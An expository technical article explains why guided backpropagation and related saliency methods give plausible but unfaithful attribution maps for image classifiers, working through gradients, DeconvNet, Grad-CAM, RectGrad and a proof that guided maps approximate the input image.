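# Why guided backpropagation and similar explanation methods look right but do not show what the model computes

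## What an attribution map is supposed to show

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a picture that gives each pixel of an input image a score meant to show that pixel's part in a model's output. Researchers draw such maps mostly for image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph to a class such as "gazelle" or "spoon". Nobody can read the reasons for a classification directly from a network's millions of learned numbers, so a picture of the pixels that mattered looks like a good substitute. Many methods start from the network's output and work backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a score. Guided backpropagation, one such method, discards negative values on the way back and tends to produce clean drawings of the object in the photograph, but a clean drawing does not necessarily show how the classifier works.

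### From pixels to logits

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, over this input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a 3×3 filter with +1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right detects vertical edges. The products sum to zero on a uniform patch and to a large number where a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right. Each filter produces its own grid of results, called a feature map.

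The network then applies the ReLU, the function max(0, t), to every value, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without nonlinear steps like this one, the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. Pooling shrinks the feature maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block (max-pooling). Further filters work on the smaller maps, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The network ends with dense layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last dense layer gives one number per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

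*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used a network of this kind for small pictures such as handwritten digits. The network has a layer of 32 filters of 5×5 weights, then pooling, 64 more filters of the same size, pooling again, a dense layer of 1,024 units and ten outputs.

Attribution methods usually explain the logit, which is the score for a single class, rather than the probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using the logit when generating images that maximise a class's score.

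### The derivative of a logit

The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel's value changes while all other pixels stay fixed. If the derivative is 4, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.04. A gradient map is the attribution map made of these derivatives, one for each pixel.

The gradient is a complete explanation for the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which Adebayo and colleagues use as an example. The function is like a classifier for images of two pixels. If the weights are w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 and the image is x = (2, 5), the score is 6 − 5 = 1 and the gradient is (3, −1), the same as the weights. The gradient is the same for every image, and it gives the exact effect of a change of any size, so raising the first pixel by 10 raises the score by 30. Anyone who knows the gradient can calculate the score of any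 image, and a model with different weights has a different gradient.

Even for this linear model, an attribution map could address two different questions. The gradient measures how the score would change if the inputs changed. The products wᵢxᵢ, here 6 and −5, show how each input contributed to the score of 1. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes these products as a sensible measure of each input's contribution in a linear system. Both the gradient and the products depend on the model's weights.

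A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it. This is the idea behind the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues. Around an image I₀ they write the class score as

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀,

and treat w as they would treat the weights of a linear model. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train the network, finds w in a single backward pass. At a convolution the signal passes through the same filter, flipped. At a ReLU it passes wherever the input on the way forward was positive, and stops elsewhere. At a max-pooling layer it goes only to the position that held the largest value. For a colour image there are three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one of greatest magnitude.

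With this approximation, w applies only to one image and its immediate surroundings. For example, if f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the derivative at x = 2 is zero because the function has levelled off. This is called saturation, and it means that a pixel can be responsible for a high score and still have a gradient of zero.

### Why gradient maps look like noise

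*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) noted that researchers had little insight into the internal operation of these networks. The gradient map was a way to study it that took little computation. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and to some extent they did. The group combined the maps with colour-based segmentation and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where a program must draw a box around the object. Their entry failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. This was a respectable result for a network whose training data contained no object positions.

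People found the gradient maps disappointing. Smilkov and colleagues show one for a gazelle in which bright points are scattered, seemingly at random, and match the animal only roughly. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes raw gradient maps as noisy.

Part of the reason is that the derivative changes abruptly from one image to the next. Smilkov and colleagues altered a photograph gradually, by a total amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. Differentiation exaggerates small, rapid ripples in any function. A ripple with a hundredth of the height of a broad wave and a hundred times its frequency has slopes just as steep. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) states as a theorem that the gradient amplifies high-frequency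 features. Adding layers seems to make the changes more abrupt. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proves that in a plain ReLU network with L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, or about a thousandth for ten layers. The theorem covers untrained networks and compares different inputs, not neighbouring pixels, so it bears on the abrupt changes between images but only indirectly on the speckle within one map.

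Max-pooling also adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradients, because it sends the backward signal to one position in each block and zeros to the rest. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in ResNet50, a standard network, and a similar trend in an untrained ResNet50. The gradients had much less of this fine-grained structure when average-pooling replaced max-pooling.

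Does the speckle tell us anything about the model, then? Smilkov and colleagues left open that it might: perhaps those scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to rule this out for at least some of it. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10×10 patch of random values, and trained a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the class, yet the gradient map was not zero there. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. That seems to me too quick a word for it

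The map correctly shows that changing the patch would change the logit. But the experiment shows that a high score is not a reliable sign of useful evidence.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute the speckle to the network's reliance on fine detail. When they trained networks with a smoothed version of the ReLU, the gradient maps became smoother too. Muzellec and colleagues, however, filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and found that it still predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as before. The two groups disagree about how useful the speckle is to a reader, but neither doubts that the gradient map, speckle included, is the true derivative.

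Most people who wanted explanations wanted cleaner-looking maps. Smilkov and colleagues' SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. Other methods estimate each pixel's influence over larger changes, to get around saturation. Guided backpropagation and its predecessor, deconvolution, alter the backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare against, so they judged the maps by eye. They looked at whether the highlights fell on the object and whether the maps for two objects in one picture differed. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps in their comparison, though it did badly on some images with uniform backgrounds. It also seemed the weakest at telling the two objects apart, and they left the reason as an open question.

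### Faithful and plausible

A preference for highlights on the object conflates two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful if it correctly represents how the model produced its output. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg write about language models, but the distinction also applies to images. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong.

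Whether an attribution map is faithful depends on the claim it is used to support. A gradient map is perfectly faithful to how the logit responds to tiny changes in the input, but it can mislead a reader who takes it to show which pixels made the score high, as it would for the saturated function above. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

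An attribution map can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. A linear classifier might tell handwritten ones from zeros by the ink in the middle of the picture, where a one has its stroke and a zero has its hole. Its gradient map is a bright blob in the centre. The map is faithful because it consists of the classifier's weights, and plausible because people can easily see why the centre matters.

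Now suppose that the images of one class contain a faint pattern of scattered pixels, too weak for a person to notice, and that the classifier's weights are concentrated on those pixels. The gradient map shows scattered dots. It is exactly as faithful as the blob was, but nobody finds it convincing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that standard datasets are in fact full of patterns that are highly predictive but incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a reply to their work, describes such patterns as noise-like.

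An edge detector can produce a map that is plausible but unfaithful. It is a classical image-processing method that marks sharp transitions in a picture, with no classifier and no training. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on photographs and got drawings strikingly similar to some attribution maps. If the photograph shows a bird on a branch, a drawing presented as the explanation for the class "bird" will outline the bird even if the classifier relied on the branch.

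Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier's outputs by highlighting random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong and random content words when it is right. Neither kind of highlighting is faithful to how the classifier works, but the content words look more convincing, so a user who trusts the better-looking explanations will make better decisions. An explanation can therefore measurably help people without containing any information about how the model reached its output.

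The blob and the edge drawing look right. The dust looks wrong, and so would a map of random numbers. People cannot tell which maps are faithful by looking at them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and need no explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that a heat map on the expected object may come from a sound model and a sound method, or from a flawed model and a method that hides the flaw. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers have only indirect tests for faithfulness, which can disagree across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)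 still calls measuring it an open problem.

A map that looks right is evidence about the model only to the extent that a different model would have given a different map. If we swap the weights of the two-pixel classifier, its gradient changes from (3, −1) to (−1, 3). A method that simply returned the pixel values would give (2, 5) both times, yet its map of a real photograph would look convincing because it would be a copy of the photograph. Randomisation tests apply this reasoning to real networks by replacing learned weights or training labels with random ones and checking whether the map changes. Guided backpropagation falls between the gradient and the method that returns pixel values. Its maps depend on the early trained layers, but they hardly change when we choose a different class or replace the later layers, because the method makes a small change to the backward pass at each ReLU.

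## How guided backpropagation changes the gradient

The gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation differ only in how they send a signal back through ReLUs. Simonyan and colleagues compared the gradient with DeconvNet, the deconvolution method that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013, and showed that both use the same arithmetic for convolutions and max-pooling. In a purely linear model, which has no ReLUs, all three methods give the same map, as Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) point out in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

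### Three rules for one step

In the forward pass, a single ReLU receives a value y and outputs max(0, y). In the backward pass, it receives a signal R from the layer above. In the true backward pass, R is the derivative of the logit with respect to the ReLU's output, so it is positive if a stronger response from this unit would raise the logit and negative if it would lower it. Each method has its own rule for computing the signal T that the ReLU passes back towards the pixels. In the formulas below, 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

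| Method | Rule | y = 2, R = 3 | y = 2, R = −3 | y = −2, R = 3 | y = −2, R = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | T = 1[y > 0] · R | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | T = 1[R > 0] · R | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | T = 1[y > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The condition y > 0 comes from calculus. A ReLU with a negative input outputs zero, and still outputs zero if the input changes slightly, so its derivative there is zero. The condition R > 0 has no basis in calculus. When y = 2 and R = −3, the correct value to pass back is −3, but both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation replace it with 0. When y = −2 and R = 3, DeconvNet also passes back 3, although the unit was off and could not have affected the logit.

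Nie and colleagues call the condition on R the backward ReLU because it applies max(0, ·) to the returning signal. In their survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), Rahman, Calhoun and Plis call methods with altered rules of this sort "modified backpropagation".

The backward ReLU acts on the sum of the signals a unit receives from the layer above. If a unit receives +3 along one connection and −1 along another, it passes on 2. If it receives +1 and −3, it passes on 0 instead of −2. Negative weights therefore still affect each sum, but the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. Because this happens at every ReLU on the way down, it has a much larger effect than deleting the negative values from a finished gradient map, where all the subtraction has already taken place. A guided map can still contain negative values, because the last step to the pixels uses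 the first layer's filters, which have negative weights, and no ReLU follows it.

### What the inventors wanted to see

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know what pattern in an image activated a particular unit in a network. The procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* runs an image forward, keeps one activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero and sends the result back down. At each layer, the method, called DeconvNet, unpools, rectifies and filters. Unpooling uses "switches", which record the position of the largest value in each pooling block. DeconvNet rectifies because the feature maps that leave a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of one should not be negative either. This makes sense for reconstructing a layer's activity, but it would be a poor reason for changing a derivative, which can be negative.

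Because DeconvNet ignores y, only the switches tie the shape of its picture to a particular image. This became a problem for Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), who built networks without max-pooling in *Striving for Simplicity*. They shrank the feature maps with convolutions that move two positions at a time. One of these networks had an error rate of 9.08 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 9.74 per cent for the version with pooling. A network without pooling has no switches, so DeconvNet produces the same picture of a unit for every image.

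That was good enough for the first three layers, where each unit responds to a fairly fixed pattern. For higher layers, DeconvNet produced no sharp, recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues reasoned that units high in the network respond to many images that look quite different, so no single picture can represent what activates them, and a useful reconstruction has to depend on a particular image. The gradient's condition, y > 0, adds this dependence because different images activate different units. Guided backpropagation requires both this condition and DeconvNet's.

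They chose the name because the method "adds an additional guidance signal from the higher layers to usual backpropagation". "Guided" thus refers to the sign of R, which comes from those layers. The definition does not use human expectations about what the picture should show, outlines of objects, or any other outside information. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the rule in the same terms, as a combination of a mask from the forward activations and a mask from the values coming back.

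Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative signals because they wanted to see what increased the activation of the unit under study, and these signals belong to neurons that reduce it. They also wanted a first impression of how well a network without pooling could be run backwards to approximately recover its input. They recommended guided backpropagation partly because its reconstructions were more accurate. When the goal is to reconstruct the input, a map succeeds if it resembles the photograph.

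Springenberg et al. compared the three methods visually. They added max-pooling to the network after training to give DeconvNet its switches. Since this might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures both times. They stated in the caption to their diagram of the rules that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. But they also applied the method to the largest activation in the layer just before the softmax, and when the chosen unit is a logit, a picture of what activates it is easy to mistake for an explanation of the classification.

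### Two opposite classes with the same map

A network with a two-pixel input is small enough to work through by hand. Let the image be x = (1, 0), and let the hidden layer have eight filters at angles 45° apart. The filter at angle θ has weights (cos θ, sin θ), so its weighted sum on this image is cos θ. Only the filters at 0°, 45° and −45° are active after the ReLU, because the sums at ±90° are zero and the other three are negative.

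Two logits, A and B, are weighted sums of the filters' responses. All weights that do not appear in the table are 0.

| Filter | Its weights | Response to x | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | +1 | −1 |
| −45° | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 | +1 | −1 |
| 135° | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Logit A is 1.41 − 1 = 0.41 and logit B is 1 − 1.41 = −0.41, so the classifier chooses A.

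For the gradient of A, we add up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight in A:

−(1, 0) + (0.71, 0.71) + (0.71, −0.71) = (0.41, 0).

The same sum for B gives (−0.41, 0), which is exactly opposite to the gradient for A, as it should be. Brightening the first pixel raises A and lowers B.

Guided backpropagation drops every filter with a negative weight. For A it keeps the filters at 45° and −45°, which add up to (1.41, 0). For B it keeps only the filter at 0°, which gives (1, 0). Researchers normally rescale a map to a standard range before displaying it. If we divide each of these maps by its length, both become (1, 0), which is the input image, even though the two maps share no filters.

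DeconvNet also drops the negative weights, but it lets the inactive filter at 135° through. Its map for A is

(0.71, 0.71) + (0.71, −0.71) + (−0.71, 0.71) = (0.71, 0.71),

which points 45° away from the input. It would be (0.71, 0.71) for any other image as well, because nothing in the calculation depends on x. This is the difficulty that Springenberg and colleagues had with networks without pooling.

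I chose the weights so that the copies would be exact. A logit with a positive weight on the 45° filter alone would have a guided map of (0.71, 0.71), which is a poor copy of (1, 0). Whatever the weights, active filters point less than 90° away from the input, so adding them up with positive weights gives a vector that also leans towards the input. With many random filters, the sideways parts cancel out, and Nie and colleagues prove that the guided map then approximates the input whichever logit we explain.

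### Evidence against a class

The example also shows that guided backpropagation loses the contributions against each class. Each filter contributes its response times its weight to a logit. The contributions to A are 1.41 in favour and 1 against, and those to B are 1 in favour and 1.41 against. If we multiply the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel, and add up the results, we get the two logits, 0.41 for A and −0.41 for B. The match is exact because the network has no constant terms. Doing the same with the unscaled guided maps gives 1.41 for A and 1 for B, which are only the contributions in favour.

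Guided backpropagation does preserve how much support each class has from the active filters, but both classes have some. A wins because the evidence against each class cancels only part of the evidence for A but more than all of the evidence for B. Guided backpropagation removes this opposing evidence. The only remaining sign of A's advantage is that its map is longer, 1.41 against 1, and rescaling removes that too. Even without rescaling, B would appear to have about 70 per cent as much support as A, although B's logit is negative. The guided map for B also gives the wrong sign for the logit's response, since brightening the first pixel makes B less likely to win.

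Some users of the method think it is right to leave out negative evidence. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2017), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell which way up a photograph is and used a variant of guided backpropagation to explain its answers. They point out that a pixel can have a large derivative because it suppresses a feature that would have lowered the score, which makes the pixel evidence that the feature is absent. Any photograph lacks far more features than it contains, so they would rather see the pixels that activate features. A positive value in their map requires at least one path from the pixel to the output along which every unit is active and every derivative is positive.

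I find this persuasive for absent features, because a map of everything missing from a photograph would be hard to read. But the backward ReLU also removes the negative effect of features that are present. In the two-pixel example, the filter at 0° has the strongest response, and it counts against A. The same thing could easily happen with photographs. One of Joshi and Guerzhoy's maps outlines a light fixture in a photograph that the network oriented correctly, and they take the fixture to be the cue. A fixture that hangs from the ceiling is evidence for one orientation and, presumably, against the other three. If the filters that respond to it also give some support to a wrong orientation, the guided map for that orientation can show the fixture too. Joshi and Guerzhoy call their interpretations speculative.

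Because guided backpropagation deletes negative signals early, it can produce the same map for two classes with opposite gradients. It can also produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey list it and DeconvNet among the methods without implementation invariance, the property that such networks receive the same map. Suppose we add two more copies of the 45° filter to the example, with weights +3 and −3 in logit A. They cancel for every image, so neither the logit nor its gradient changes. But guided backpropagation keeps the copy with +3 and discards the copy with −3, so the map for A moves from (1.41, 0) to (3.54, 2.12).

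### Guided Grad-CAM and RectGrad

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. They propose Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a coarse class map to keep the fine detail and make the result depend on the class.

The coarse map, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The network still has a grid of positions at this stage, but its filters already respond to such things as parts of objects. For each feature map Aᵏ, Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the logit with respect to every value in the feature map and averages these derivatives into one weight, αₖ. It then calculates

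L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

In VGG-16, a standard network, this gives 14×14 values for a 224×224-pixel image, so each value covers a block 16 pixels wide. Grad-CAM also discards negative results, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. But Grad-CAM applies max(0, ·) only after summing the weighted feature maps, so evidence against a class can still cancel evidence for it at this layer.

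Selvaraju and colleagues combine the two maps by enlarging L to the size of the image, smoothing between its values, and multiplying it by the guided map at every pixel. Suppose an edge on the cat's ear and an edge on the dog's muzzle both have a guided value of 5, and the coarse map for "cat" is 0.9 over the ear and 0.1 over the muzzle. The products are 4.5 and 0.5, so the dog's edge is much fainter than the cat's in the combined map.

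The combined map depends on the class, but nearly all of this dependence comes from the coarse map. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Guided Grad-CAM highlights the cat's stripes, and they describe the stripes as important for predicting "tiger cat". The map is weak evidence for this claim, though the claim may well be true. Grad-CAM shows that the region favours the class, but guided backpropagation produces the stripes there for "boxer" as well. If two breeds of cat had similar coarse maps, their combined maps would show much the same stripes.

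RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient, makes it harder for a signal to pass each ReLU. Kim and colleagues proposed it because they thought that irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLUs and cause the speckle in gradient maps. If a = max(0, y) is the unit's activation, the rule is

T = 1[a · R > τ] · R.

The product a · R is roughly the unit's contribution to the logit, and τ is a threshold. At the image, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel values and sets negative products to zero. With τ = 0, a signal passes only if a and R are both positive. This is the guided rule, so in this case RectGrad equals the guided map times the input.

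Kim and colleagues set τ in each layer at a chosen percentile of the products. The maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations in a ReLU network are zero, which keeps τ near zero too. These maps resembled guided backpropagation times the input. The maps became sparser above the 80th percentile, and above the 95th, the map for a cabbage butterfly was concentrated on the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for most of their comparisons, and they say that RectGrad is sensitive to the class at that setting.

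Whatever the tests show, a higher threshold does not bring back the evidence against a class. Kim and colleagues defend leaving it out with an example of their own. Let the score be

a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b,

with activations (3, 2, 1, 0). The contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. A rule that looked for the largest activation would select a₁, and one that looked for the largest derivative would select a₄, which contributes nothing. The largest contribution regardless of sign is that of a₃. RectGrad selects a₂. Kim and colleagues argue that a classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, so the important units are the ones that contribute most towards a large logit.

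This is a reasonable way to find the best evidence for a class, but it can leave out the main reason for the score. In the example, the contributions add up to −77 because a₃ contributes −100. Someone who wanted to know why the class had such a low score would see the unit that added 20 but not a₃.

The final multiplication by the input creates another problem, which *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) illustrates with photographs of great grey owls. Researchers usually shift the pixel values of ImageNet photographs so that they centre on zero. A mid-range pixel then has a value close to zero, so its score is also close to zero, however strongly the logit depends on it. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel would get a score of 0 from any network. The paper proposes dropping the multiplication and keeping the rest of RectGrad.

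## Why the map becomes a copy of the input

In the two-pixel example, guided backpropagation copied the input because the weights were hand-picked. Nie and colleagues prove that random weights also produce a copy if there are enough filters. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a clear picture of a cat in its map cannot be evidence that it recognises cats.

### The map as a sum of filters

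The theorem is about a network with three layers: the input, a convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a dense layer that produces the logits. There are N filters with p weights each. Sliding them over the image amounts to cutting it into overlapping patches of p values and applying every filter to every patch. Let uⱼ be the j-th patch, wᵢ the i-th filter, and vᵢⱼ the output weight that connects filter i's response at patch j to the chosen logit. The logit is then

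S = Σⱼ Σᵢ vᵢⱼ · max(0, wᵢ·uⱼ),

where wᵢ·uⱼ is the filter's weighted sum on the patch.

On the way back, the signal that arrives at each ReLU is simply the output weight vᵢⱼ. Guided backpropagation lets it pass if it is positive and the filter was active on that patch, and the convolution then multiplies it by the filter's own weights. Each patch therefore contributes a patch-sized block to the map:

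bⱼ = Σᵢ max(0, vᵢⱼ) · 1[wᵢ·uⱼ > 0] · wᵢ.

The map is the sum of these blocks, each placed at its patch's position. The gradient's formula has vᵢⱼ in place of max(0, vᵢⱼ), and DeconvNet's has no condition on wᵢ·uⱼ.

### Two averages

Nie and colleagues draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. With many filters, the sum over i is close to N times the average of one term. The output weights are independent of the filters, so this average is the product of two simpler averages.

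The first is the average of max(0, v). Half of the output weights are negative and become zero, while the positive half average about 0.80c. Overall, the average is

∫₀^∞ v · e^(−v²/2c²) / (c√(2π)) dv = c/√(2π) ≈ 0.40c.

Without the backward ReLU the average would be zero, because positive and negative weights would cancel.

The second is the average of the filters that are active on the patch, counting inactive ones as zero. We can split each filter into a part along the patch's direction and a sideways part at right angles to it. Only the part along the patch determines whether the filter is active. A Gaussian filter is equally likely to lean to any side, so the sideways parts cancel on average. The part along the patch must be positive for the filter to be active, and the calculation above gives its average as c/√(2π). The average filter is therefore

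c/√(2π) · uⱼ/‖uⱼ‖,

where ‖uⱼ‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared values. This vector points in exactly the patch's own direction.

| Method | Average of the output weight | Average of the filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | c/√(2π) · uⱼ/‖uⱼ‖ | 0 |
| DeconvNet | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | c/√(2π) · uⱼ/‖uⱼ‖ | c²/(2π) · uⱼ/‖uⱼ‖ |

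The product in the last row does not depend on the class. A different logit has different output weights, but they come from the same distribution and have the same average after the backward ReLU. Changing the class therefore changes only the random error around that average, and this error matters less as the number of filters grows.

For the gradient, the average is zero, so only the random error remains. Nie and colleagues show that the map then looks like Gaussian noise. This is the correct result, because a random network computes a random function and there is no reason for its derivative to resemble the input image.

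The faint trace of the image that their proof finds "buried" in the gradient's noise comes from an error. The formula treats each inactive filter as a random vector at right angles to the patch, but an inactive filter contributes zero. The random vector also averages to zero, so the theorem about guided backpropagation still holds. With the correct value, the trace disappears because the gradient's noise has the same variance in every direction.

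### What the approximation hides

The theorem states that the guided map is approximately x, the input image. But the blocks contain uⱼ/‖uⱼ‖, which has the direction of the patch but not its length. In their Appendix B, Nie and colleagues deal with this by assuming that all patches have the same length. They also ignore the borders of the image, where fewer patches overlap. Without these assumptions, each pixel value appears in the map multiplied by

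N · c²/(2π) · Σ 1/‖uⱼ‖,

where the sum runs over the patches that contain the pixel.

This factor is always positive, so every pixel keeps its sign, but it varies across the image. For example, patches with values (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1, so a faint pattern comes out as strong as a bold one. If pixel values are centred on zero, patches close to mid-grey have the smallest lengths and are amplified the most. The result is a copy of the photograph with more even contrast across regions.

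The guided map doesn't preserve a patch's length because the first layer affects the map only through which filters are active. Doubling every value in the patch leaves the same filters active. *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016) makes the same point about measurements that record only signs, from which one can recover a signal's direction but not its length.

*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) compares the information in the active ReLUs and pooling switches to the phase of a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. The phase gives the position of each wave's crests, and the amplitude gives their height. The edges in a photograph remain recognisable if the amplitudes are random but the phases are kept. Likewise, the active ReLUs and pooling switches record where a pattern is and which sign it has, but not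 how strong it is.

The approximation also leaves out the filters' step size. Nie and colleagues used 7×7 filters that move two pixels at a time, so each pixel that isn't near the border lies in 9, 12 or 16 patches, depending on whether its row and column numbers are odd or even. Even with an unlimited number of filters, the copy would have a faint grid over it. They noticed grid-like textures in maps from both random and trained ResNet50 networks, and suspected that connections bypassing some of the layers caused them. ResNet50 also begins with 7×7 filters that move two pixels at a time, so uneven coverage may be part of the cause.

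### Why small filters matter

The number of filters needed depends on their size. An active filter's part along the patch averages 0.80c, but its sideways part is roughly c√p long, where p is the number of weights. That is about 5c for a 3×3 filter on a colour image, which has 27 weights, and about 12c for a 7×7 filter, which has 147. A hidden unit connected to a whole 224×224 colour image has 150,528 weights and a sideways part of about 388c. Averaging over N filters shrinks the sideways part by a factor of √N, so the number of filters must grow in proportion to p.

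Nie and colleagues estimate this number using a bound from Lugosi and Mendelson's *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (2017). If each filter has p weights, about p/ε² filters are enough to bring the average filter within a distance ε of its true value. A 3×3×3 filter has 27 weights, so for an error of 0.1, about 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters are enough, which is on the order of 10³. Lugosi and Mendelson prove their bound for a special estimator rather than a plain average, but they note that similar bounds hold for the plain average when extreme values are rare, as they are for Gaussian weights.

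If c = 1, the true average has a length of only 0.40, so an error of 0.1 is a quarter of the quantity being estimated. The bound leaves out some factors and the randomness of the output weights. It shows how the number of filters needed grows with their size, but it does not guarantee a good copy with exactly 2,700 filters.

Nie and colleagues tested the theorem with a 224×224-pixel photograph of a tabby cat. They drew all weights from a truncated Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and explained the largest logit. In a convolutional network with 256 filters of 7×7×3, the guided map clearly showed the cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet maps were noise. When they replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected layer of 4,096 hidden units, all three methods gave noise.

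By the bound, an error of 0.1 would require about 14,700 filters of size 7×7×3, far more than 256. The map is still recognisable because the patches overlap. Each pixel lies in about 12 patches and so receives about 12 estimates, whose errors largely cancel.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. A single term in a block has an average of length c²/(2π) and a typical length of c²√p/2. If each pixel lies in m patches, the ratio of noise to copy in the finished map is about

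π · √(p / (mN)).

This gives 0.7 for the convolutional network and 19 for the fully connected one. The fully connected network also produces a copy of the cat, but the noise is 19 times as strong as the copy.

Next, Nie and colleagues varied the number of filters and hidden units. They reduced the image for the fully connected network to 64×64 pixels to save computation. Increasing these numbers improved the guided map in both networks, but even with 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network produced a worse map than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

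The ratio of noise to copy should be nearly the same for both networks, about 1.3 with 70,000 hidden units and 1.4 with 64 filters, so the comparison is less one-sided than those counts make it look. The convolutional network also applies its 64 filters at 109×109 positions, which gives it about 760,000 ReLUs. Nie and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and the convolutional network's map had about 12 times as many pixels, which makes a shape easier to see through the noise.

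Local connections reduce the number of weights needed to copy the input. The 64 filters have 9,408 weights in total, while the fully connected network's 70,000 hidden units need 860 million for a much smaller image. Ordinary convolutional networks have enough filters to copy their input, but a fully connected network would need an impractical number of units to copy a photograph of normal size.

### DeconvNet and max-pooling

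DeconvNet's map of the cat was noise because its filters average to zero and the three-layer network has no pooling switches to make the map depend on the image.

Suppose we add max-pooling after the ReLUs, and one filter's responses in a 2×2 block are 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.2. The backward signal goes only to the position with 0.7. DeconvNet does not check whether the filter was active there, but it must have been, because its response was the largest in the block and greater than zero. Max-pooling thus supplies the missing condition, so the average filter again points roughly along the patch. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. The gradient and guided maps changed little.

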